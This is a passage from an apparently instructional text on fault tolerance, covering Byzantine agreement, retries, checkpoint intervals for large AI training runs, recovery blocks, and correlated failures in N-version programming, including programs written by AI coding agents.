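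With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if the generals can send only unsigned messages. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order, so Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before and must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition.

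Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems often go wrong, and refer to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof. They then extend the three-general result to larger groups by supposing that some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then divide the 3f roles among themselves, each acting out f of them. One traitor among the three would control at most f roles, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. At least 3f+1 generals are therefore necessary. The minimum is the same for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of one another.

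Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it was, and each then takes the majority of the three reports. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they see the same three orders and reach the same decision. This takes 9 messages. For more traitors, the lieutenants must repeat the exchange in further rounds, and the number of messages rises steeply, to 156 for seven generals with two traitors and 3,609 for ten generals with three.

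Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f+1 generals. If a treacherous commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can show each other both orders and know that he is the traitor. Three generals can then cope with one traitor among them, and the method works for any number of traitors. But a majority vote on the generals' own opinions still takes 2f+1 generals, because a loyal minority loses the vote even when every message is genuine.

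Agreement also can't correct a bad input. If the only sensor is faulty, the controllers will at best agree on the same wrong temperature. The greenhouse therefore needs several sensors as well as several controllers. Three of each can tolerate one Byzantine fault among the six without signatures. For each reading, the sensor acts as the commander and the three controllers as lieutenants, which makes four parties. After exchanging reports, the working controllers hold the same three readings, at least two of which are correct, and each controller takes the majority. The fan motor then needs a final vote on the three controllers' commands, and the component that counts that vote has to work.

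## Use time as a backup: repeat, roll back, restart

Three sensors and three controllers cost about three times as much as one of each, and they draw power whether or not anything fails. Temporal redundancy needs only one component and enough spare time to use it again. It has six common forms:

| Method | Faults it can remove | What must notice the fault first | Cost in delay and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
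| Retry or retransmission | Brief disturbances, lost messages | A missing acknowledgement or an error code | A wait and another attempt, only after a failure |
| Repeated computation with comparison | Transient faults that produce a wrong answer | The comparison | At least double, every time |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Transient faults and crashes in long jobs | A crash, an error report or a failed check | Regular saving, plus repeated work after a failure |
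| Watchdog restart | Hangs and some crashes | A timer that runs out | The timeout, the restart and any unsaved work |
| Planned restart | Errors that build up slowly, such as leaked memory | Nothing | A short outage at a time the operator chooses |
| Recovery block | Design faults as well as transient ones | An acceptance test | Saving and testing every time, plus another program's run after a failure |

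Apart from planned restarts, these methods do nothing about a fault that goes unnoticed, so their value depends on coverage.

### Repeat a message or a calculation

Suppose the radio link between a greenhouse sensor and its controller loses 10% of messages. The sensor sends a reading, waits for an acknowledgement and tries again if none comes, up to a total of three attempts. If losses are independent, all three attempts fail 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Leaving aside lost acknowledgements, the sensor sends an average of only 1.11 messages per reading. A sensor that always sends three copies uses nearly three times as much energy.

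But radio losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose each retry after a loss fails with probability 0.8, because whatever blocked the first message is usually still there. Three attempts then leave 6.4% of readings lost (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is 64 times the 0.1% lost when failures are independent. Getting back to 0.1% would take 22 attempts. Waiting longer between attempts is often better than adding more, since a later retry is more likely to come after the disturbance has ended, but then the reading arrives late.

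Acknowledgements can also be lost. The sender can't distinguish a lost acknowledgement from a lost message, so it sometimes repeats a message that has already arrived. Repeating a temperature reading is harmless, but repeating an order to open a vent by another 10% opens it too far. Engineers therefore number the messages so that the receiver can ignore repeats, or they word the order so that repeating it has no further effect, as in "open the vent to 40%".

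A wrong calculation may leave no sign of the error. Running it twice and comparing the results can reveal the mistake, and a third run can settle a disagreement. For a yes-or-no answer, this gives the same protection as two-of-three voting. If each run is wrong 1% of the time, the method needs 2.02 runs on average, compared with three for voting, but it takes longer to produce an answer. It can also fail if a permanently damaged processor makes the same mistake on every run.

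Comparison works only if healthy machines give identical results, which much modern software does not guarantee. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta looked for servers that sometimes corrupt numbers without reporting an error. Its engineers first had to switch off several speed optimisations so that the same short training run would produce exactly the same model each time. They could then compare the saved models and find the servers whose models differed. In a job on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), these numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

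### When repetition fails

Repetition works only if something relevant has changed by the next attempt. A broken wire is still broken, and a program with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer to the same input. A long disturbance can outlast every attempt. Elusive design faults, which need rare conditions to appear, are the exception. (Asking a language model the same question several times is a special case, which a later section covers.)

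Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose 80% of faults are transient, the rest are permanent, and each retry has a 90% chance of clearing a transient fault. After one failed retry, the probability that the fault is permanent is 71%. After two it is 96%, so a third retry is probably a waste of time.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a language model in late 2025. The cluster's software restarted failed jobs automatically after about 10 minutes. Four of the 12 series of restarts got training going again, three of them at the first retry. Another series failed 30 times in a row. Most of the unsuccessful series came from software or network problems that a restart could not fix. Some retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the licences after a hardware replacement, so the job could not get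 the 60 machines it needed.

As a remedy, Lablup proposes doubling the wait after each failure and choosing the response by error code. The system would retry immediately after an application error, do a reset first after a fault in the links between GPUs, and call an engineer if a GPU has dropped off its connection. Meta's communication software similarly retries after timeouts and network errors but stops immediately on errors that usually indicate a bug or broken hardware.

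### How often to save a checkpoint

Restarting from the beginning after every failure is impractical for a long job. Lablup's cluster ran for an average of 56.2 hours between failures. If failures come at a constant rate, a 20-day job that started over after each one would take about 33 years on average. Engineers therefore save checkpoints of the job's state at intervals and roll back to the latest one after a failure.

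Frequent saving wastes time on checkpoints, and infrequent saving wastes more work when a failure comes. Let C be the time the job stops for each save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The share of time lost is

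W = C/T + T/(2M).

Setting the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval and the smallest loss:

T = √(2CM), W = √(2C/M).

Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* introduced this rule in 1974. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) notes that the average loss of T/2 does not depend on the statistical pattern of failures, as long as they occur independently of the saves. Restart time adds to the total loss but doesn't change the best interval, because it is the same whatever T is.

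Young's rule is an approximation that works when saves and restarts are short compared with M. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) gives an example with a failure every hour, a one-second save and a four-minute recovery. The rule gives an interval of 1.41 minutes, while 1.48 minutes maximises availability. A designer may care more about energy than time, and *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) treats the two as separate objectives.

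Lablup estimated that each save stopped training for 18 seconds. With a mean of 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval between saves is about 45 minutes, but the cluster saved every 133.5 minutes. An interval x times the best one multiplies the loss by (x + 1/x)/2, so the cluster's interval, about three times the best one, raised the loss only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The average failure destroyed 0.98 hours of work, slightly less than the 1.1 hours expected if failures fell halfway between saves on average. One reason is that operators stopped some runs just after a save.

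Rollback also assumes that the checkpoint is sound. If an error goes unnoticed for long enough, every saved copy may contain it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) calculates this risk for a system that keeps only its last few checkpoints and must start from scratch if none of them is sound. For example, if a system keeps five checkpoints taken 45 minutes apart and an error is noticed four hours after it occurred, all five were saved after the error.

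### Interruptions in large AI training runs

Most large training jobs need every GPU to work at once, so one failure stops them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days for Meta's language model Llama 3, 419 unexpected and 47 planned. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 103 recoveries during about 20 days of training on 6,144 GPUs. The table applies Young's rule to these runs and to Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, assuming that each save stops training for 18 seconds, as on Lablup's cluster.

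| Training run | GPUs | Mean time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 2025 | 480 | 56.2 hours | 45 minutes | 1.3% |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 13 minutes | 4.6% |
| Llama 3, 2024 (unexpected only) | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 11 minutes | 5.7% |
| Meta's estimate, 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 18% |

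The two newer runs had nearly twice as many interruptions per GPU as Llama 3, although the three reports count interruptions slightly differently.

Engineers can reduce C itself. Reflection AI's system copies the state into ordinary memory and writes it to storage while training continues, so the job hardly stops. One full checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, and the company describes the overhead as negligible. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead.

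Once saving takes this little time, restarting accounts for most of the remaining lost time. Reflection AI's job took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first step after a failure, then typically another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed. Nineteen times, it crashed again before it had finished speeding up. ByteDance keeps self-tested spare machines running, and one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

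Restarting a training run on 100,000 GPUs takes about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues avoid the full restart by dividing the GPUs into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the other groups keep training. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy group and contributes a correction of zero to that step, after which all the copies match again. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. The 3-minute figure comes from a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs, and the evidence that the method doesn't harm the model comes from tests on only 256.

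### Restart by watchdog or by plan

A program that hangs produces no error message. A watchdog is a timer that a healthy program keeps resetting, and it forces a restart if it runs out. The timeout has to be long enough to spare jobs that are merely slow, but a hung machine sits idle until it expires. Meta's training steps take about 20 seconds, and its timeout is 60 seconds. Wan and colleagues found that hangs made up 9.9% of incidents at ByteDance, and that a standard timeout can leave a stalled job undetected for 30 or 60 minutes. At Reflection AI, a bug in a communication library kept network card failures from showing up as errors, so jobs stalled until a watchdog ended them.

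A restart clears whatever was wrong in the machine's memory. Operating-system faults interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 39 times, and rebooting usually fixed them. A watchdog timer triggers a restart when a program stops resetting it, so it can't detect a program that keeps resetting the timer while computing nonsense.

Planned restarts clear such errors before they cause a failure. They help only if a program becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs, as one that leaks memory does. If the failure rate is constant, restarting adds downtime without making a failure less likely. A planned restart is also a chance to install fixes. Reflection AI relaunched its job with all its accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, and the fixes raised the share of productive time from 73.2% to 92.3%. ByteDance avoids some planned outages by holding code updates until a failure forces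 a restart.

### Recovery blocks

Rolling back and running the same program again does not remove a solid design fault. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, addressed errors from "residual design inadequacies" as well as hardware malfunctions. His recovery block works as follows:

1. Save the state that the program may change.
2. Run the primary program.
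3. Apply an acceptance test to the result, and continue if it passes.
4. If it fails, restore the saved state, run an alternate program and test again.
5. If no alternate passes, report a failure to the surrounding program, which may have a recovery block of its own.

In the greenhouse, the primary might compute the cheapest heating plan for the night. The test checks that the plan keeps the predicted temperature between 12 and 25 degrees, and the alternate is a simple fixed schedule. The alternate runs only if the primary's plan fails the test, so on most nights the system does little more computing than the primary would alone.

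Suppose the primary is wrong on 100 nights in 10,000, and the test catches 95% of wrong plans and never rejects a good one. The alternate runs when the test rejects the primary's plan, and it is wrong on a tenth of those nights. On average, the test misses 5 of the primary's wrong plans and 0.5 of the alternate's. On another 9 nights it rejects both plans, and the grower gets an alarm. A perfect alternate would still leave 5 wrong plans in use, so the designer should improve the test first.

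The block can restore the computer's memory, but it can't undo a physical action. If the primary has already opened the greenhouse vents on a frosty night, rolling back won't reverse any cold damage to the tomatoes, so the test must come before the action. When programs exchange messages, rolling one back may force others that have used its messages to roll back too, which can set off a chain of rollbacks all the way to the start.

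### Deadlines, and time combined with copies

A deadline limits the number of attempts. Suppose a controller must close a gas valve within 1 second of a leak alarm. A message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, and the controller waits 250 milliseconds before trying again. Four attempts fit, starting at 0, 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds. In general, the number of attempts is 1 + (D − s)/w with the fraction rounded down, where D is the deadline, s the delivery time and w the wait between attempts. A disturbance that lasts the full second blocks all four, so the valve should also close by itself when messages stop arriving.

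If there is no time to wait for acknowledgements, the sender can send several copies of a message up front. Ballesteros, Barranco and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Replication of Messages for Adaptive Systems using a Holistic Approach*, do this on an Ethernet network that works in cycles of 20 milliseconds. They repeat messages to tolerate transient faults and duplicate the network to tolerate permanent ones. Their reliability model showed almost no gain from a fourth copy of the message that starts each cycle, but they send four anyway because the extra copies use so little bandwidth. For other critical messages, they propose sending fewer copies in calm conditions, to save energy, and more after a node or link fails. Their prototype could change the number of copies while running but didn't yet include the method for choosing it.

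In the greenhouse example, combining repeated attempts with a second independent radio link loses fewer readings than repetition alone. When interference comes in bursts, three attempts on one link lose 6.4% of readings, and six attempts still lose 3.3%. Splitting the six attempts evenly between two independent links reduces the loss to 0.4% (0.064²).

Processors also need spare time to rerun failed tasks. Aysan, Dobrin and Punnekkat, in *A Cascading Redundancy Approach for Dependable Real-Time Systems*, reserve this time by moving deadlines earlier. If a task must finish by time 4 and its second run would take 1 unit, the first run must finish by time 3, or earlier if other tasks need the processor then. In their example, two important tasks each use a quarter of the processor, and reserving time for second runs brings the total to 100%. A non-critical task would need another third of the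 processor. It can run while nothing fails, but the scheduler drops it during a recovery. The more important of the other two tasks also runs on several processors with a voter, because rerunning it on a broken processor would not help.

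## Make the copies fail differently, and measure it

Designers try to prevent common-cause failures by making the copies fail differently, for example by moving sensors apart or having separate teams write the software. In most experiments this has helped, though much less than it would have if the copies had failed independently.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose each of three greenhouse sensors is wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of its errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as afternoon sun. The shared cause makes a two-of-three vote wrong 0.1% of the time. The remaining errors, at 0.9% per sensor, make the vote wrong only when two sensors happen to err together, which adds 0.024%. The vote therefore fails about 0.12% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all the errors were independent.

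Engineers call the shared fraction of a channel's failures the beta factor, β. If one channel fails with probability p, a two-of-three system fails with a probability of about

βp + 3((1−β)p)².

Extra copies shrink only the second term. Going from three sensors to five cuts the failure rate from 0.124% to 0.101%, and adding more sensors can never bring it below 0.1%. If the errors were independent, the same change would cut the rate from 0.030% to 0.001%.

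Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, and describes the data as scanty. The range matters a great deal:

| β | Failure rate of two-of-three voting with 1% sensors | Improvement over one sensor | Sensor error rate needed for a system rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 34 times | 1.8% |
| 0.07 | 0.096% | 10 times | 1.0% |
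| 0.1 | 0.124% | 8 times | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 2.4 times | 0.25% |

Using a fixed β also means assuming that better components have proportionally fewer shared failures. Littlewood doubts this, because the work that removes ordinary failures may not remove the shared ones. If the grower halves each sensor's independent errors but doesn't shade any of them from the sun, the system's failure rate falls only from 0.124% to 0.106%. Shading two of the original sensors would reduce it to 0.026%. Shading one would have almost no effect, since the other two would still outvote it.

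### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without communicating, and a voter takes the majority result.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists the savings that advocates expected. Testers could run two versions on a large number of cases and accept any answer on which they agreed, so nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. One proposal was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyists. These savings all depend on the versions rarely failing together.

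Some early users needed only to detect a disagreement between two programs, not to determine which was right, because they had a safe way to respond. The flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 compare two programs and disconnect if the results differ by too much for too long, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without them. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

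*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing declined because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used different kinds of processor in the redundant channels. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure from a software design fault in systems with diverse software, but the published data were too sparse to tell whether spending the same money another way would have made the systems more reliable.

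Some kinds of diversity take less work than writing a second program. Two identical copies of a program may survive a fault if they receive slightly different inputs or run at slightly different moments. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and tolerated 82% of software failures. In another experiment, researchers changed an input slightly after a failure and ran the program again. Depending on the fault, the second run failed between 0% and 99% of the time.

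### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Teams that never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by imagining the population of programs that teams might write from one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

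If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice some inputs are always harder than others, so separately written programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

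For example, suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs, and 0.5% of programs fail on each of the others:

| | One program fails | Two programs both fail | Two-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs (1%) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Easy inputs (99%) | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| All inputs | 0.995% | 0.252% | 0.507% |
| All inputs, if failures were independent | 0.995% | 0.0099% | 0.0295% |

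Both programs fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the probability that the input is hard rises from 1% to 50%, and the probability that a second program fails rises from about 1% to 25%. Littlewood describes a similar hardware model by Hughes, in which operating conditions replace inputs. If one of two identical pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for the other pump too.

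The vote in this example only halves the failure rate, and adding versions would barely improve it. On the hard inputs, a majority fails half the time no matter how many versions vote. If 60% of programs failed on those inputs, voting would raise the failure rate there to 65% with three versions and to nearly 100% with a very large number. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no harm on average as long as no input causes more than half of the programs in the population to fail.

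They also gave an example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty they chose, it takes 17 versions to do as well. They had no data for estimating the spread. A designer today is in much the same position, because estimating θ(x) for even one input would take a large number of separately written programs.

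### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

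P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. Two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose each method has 1% of hard inputs, with the same failure rates as before:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
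|---|---|---|
| All | 0.252% | 25 times as often |
| Half | 0.130% | 13 times |
| A tenth | 0.032% | 3.2 times |
| None | 0.0075% | 0.75 times |

Copies fail together less often than independent copies would only if their failures barely overlap, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming so little overlap in a real system. Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found negative correlation only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

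The model still supports some practical advice for systems that work as long as any one version works, as when each of several channels can shut down a reactor by itself. With five versions and three equally good methods, dividing the versions 2-2-1 is better than 3-1-1. This advice does not apply to two-of-three voting, where mixing methods can be worse than using one method throughout. A very different method can also be so bad that its frequent failures cancel the benefit of the difference.

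### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly by giving the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 yes-or-no results.

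The students had 15 sample cases for debugging and were not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the acceptance tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. They estimated that the million inputs represented about 20 years of service.

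Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

Some coincidences would occur even if the programs failed independently. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate, pᵢ. The probability that no program fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1−pᵢ), and a similar sum gives the probability that exactly one fails. Subtracting both from 1 gives P, the probability that two or more fail. Over n inputs, the expected number of coincidences is nP, and the observed number K lies

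z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1−P))

standard deviations above it. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code, in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, puts the expected number at 127. The observed 1,255 gives a z of 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

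The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later found that programs could also fail together because of apparently different mistakes. Some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so one programmer may mishandle them in one part and another programmer in a different part.

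Voting nevertheless helped a lot. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the average group of three on about 40. At the same failure rates, groups of three independent programs would have failed on about one. The result supports using several versions, but not the calculation that advocates had used to predict their reliability. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

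### The critics and later experiments

The experiment drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said the students in the experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that their own studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results. Joseph added that a voter produces a wrong answer only if the failed versions make similar errors.

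Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that they had followed the published description of N-version programming, and that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They replied to Joseph's argument that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed.

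The reply is strongest on the UCLA results. In the study the critics relied on most, six teams made 82 faults that were found before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But the researchers counted identical faults and did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. In a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs, Kelly and other researchers did test for independence, and they rejected it.

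Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one problem, and they advised against relying on it in critical systems until there was more evidence. A more careful process might still make a difference.

Some of that evidence came from one of the critics. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports on 34 student teams in Hong Kong that wrote programs to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, the same task NASA's teams had programmed 17 years earlier. The students worked from a corrected specification, and each program had to pass about 1,200 tests. In 100,000 further tests, 30 of the programs never failed. Pairs of the other four failed together on 57 inputs. Given their failure rates, about 63 such coincidences would be expected if they failed independently, so overall they did not fail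 together more often than chance would predict.

That is encouraging, but it depends on only four programs, and the overall figure hides large differences between pairs. One pair failed together 25 times, when about 8 would be expected if failures were independent. Another pair never failed together, when about 17 would be expected. Both pairs that failed together included the same badly written program, whose programmers had typed in some intermediate results by hand.

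Cai and colleagues also report that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high for majority voting, because they count each failing pair in only one group of three, although it belongs to 32. Counting all 32 gives an average of 0.3 failures per 100,000 tests for three versions, compared with 139 for one, which makes three versions about 460 times as reliable.

Dependence is harder to measure with only two or three versions. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million. A single joint failure in a million tests would be good evidence against independence, but seeing none would be only weak evidence for it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that designers have to measure the reliability of the assembled system rather than multiply the failure rates of its versions.

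### Programs written by AI agents

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, but an AI coding agent (a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct code) can now produce another version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. The experiment used five agent systems with 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

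| | Knight and Leveson, 1986 | Ron and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Average failures of three programs with a vote | about 40 | 130.99 |

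The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting improved them less. Voting cut the students' failures about 18-fold and the agents' only threefold, so three agents' programs with a vote failed more often than three students' programs with a vote. The two experiments used different random inputs and different reference programs, but the gap is large.

Differences in language and supplier gave little protection. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems. (A later section looks at shared errors in language models' answers.)

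One program accounts for more than half of the average of 387.44 failures. The other 47 average 173, so voting improved on a typical program by much less than threefold. Voting easily removes a bad outlier's errors because the other two programs rarely share its faults.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 had no failures. In 10,296 of these, at least two of the programs never failed, so the majority vote was always correct. Only the other 1,548 avoided failure because imperfect programs failed on different inputs.

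The groups that did fail averaged 416 failures each, nearly all from one set of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model accounts for this quite well. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If they all failed on the same inputs, the difficulty of those inputs was 18/48, or 0.375, and a random group of three would have a wrong majority on them about 32% of the time. The observed share of groups that failed was 31.5%. Voting still helps a little here, since most programs are right, but it can't remove the shared fault.

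Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It reduces the risk of relying on a bad program when you can't tell which ones are good. But OpenAI's Codex, one of the agent systems, produced 11 programs that passed the acceptance tests, and all 11 then handled all million inputs correctly. In hindsight, any one of them would have been a better choice than an average group of three.

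They also trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults only partly supports this. The most common fault concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. The specification is clear on this point, but many agents got the geometry wrong and calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, and the circle through the points has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

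Two other conditions were truly ambiguous. The specification did not say whether to compare an angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees or to compare the complementary angle with one just above. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. A voter could then reject a program only because its programmer had read the specification differently.

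The two kinds of fault need different remedies. Clearer wording would settle the question about angles. For the circle, the specification's author could add an example with three points nearly in line, which would expose the mistake before acceptance. More versions would be a poor remedy for either. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers wrote two separate formal specifications and checked them against each other before programming began. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so the same misunderstanding could easily have affected all three.

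### Attackers and shared weaknesses

Random inputs reach a shared weakness only occasionally, but an attacker looks for it. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, distinguish three kinds of weakness that copies can share:

- The same design or operating system gives every copy the same flaw. Different algorithms, compilers and operating systems help against this.
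- A common location lets an attacker cut off all the copies at once. Separate sites with separate communication channels help.
- A common administrator or security policy lets one deceived employee open every copy. Separate administrators help, though somebody must coordinate them.

Different programs on one network under one administrator therefore remain exposed to the last two. Di Giandomenico and colleagues don't estimate how much each measure reduces the risk of a joint break-in, which they consider a hard problem in itself.

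Diversity can also make secrets less safe. Suppose three servers hold the same customer records and vote on every result. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one design within a year, independently of the others. The figure is illustrative, since nobody can measure it in advance.

| Arrangement | Attacker can force a wrong result | Attacker can read the records |
|---|---|---|
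| One server | 10% | 10% |
| Three identical servers | 10% | 10% |
| Three different servers | 2.8% | 27.1% |

An attacker must control two servers to force a wrong result, but only one to read the records. Three different servers therefore make a wrong result less likely than three identical ones would, but they make a leak more likely, because the attacker has three chances to find a weak design. If each server instead holds only a piece of each record, and reconstructing a record takes two pieces, the chance of a leak also falls to 2.8%, but no server can then process a whole record by itself.

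These probabilities also grow with time, because an attacker who has broken into one server can keep control of it while attacking the next. *The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip* (Shoker, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp, 2023) therefore combines diversity with rejuvenation, the practice of regularly restarting each copy, preferably as a different version. Suppose an attacker needs a month to break into each design. Without restarts, the attacker controls two of the three servers after two months. If the operators replace every server with a clean, different version every three weeks, the attacker has to start again each time.

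## Detect the failed part and reconfigure

Voting leaves a failed component in place. Reconfiguration changes which components do which work while the system runs, so it can remove the failed component before a second failure leaves the voter without a majority. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) models four voting processors that each fail three times per million hours. If nothing removes a failed processor, the probability that two fail during a one-hour mission and can tie the vote is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the system removes a failed processor after one second on average, the probability of failure drops to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With an average delay of five minutes, it is 8 × 10⁻¹², so reconfiguration helps much less when it is slow.

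### The steps in order

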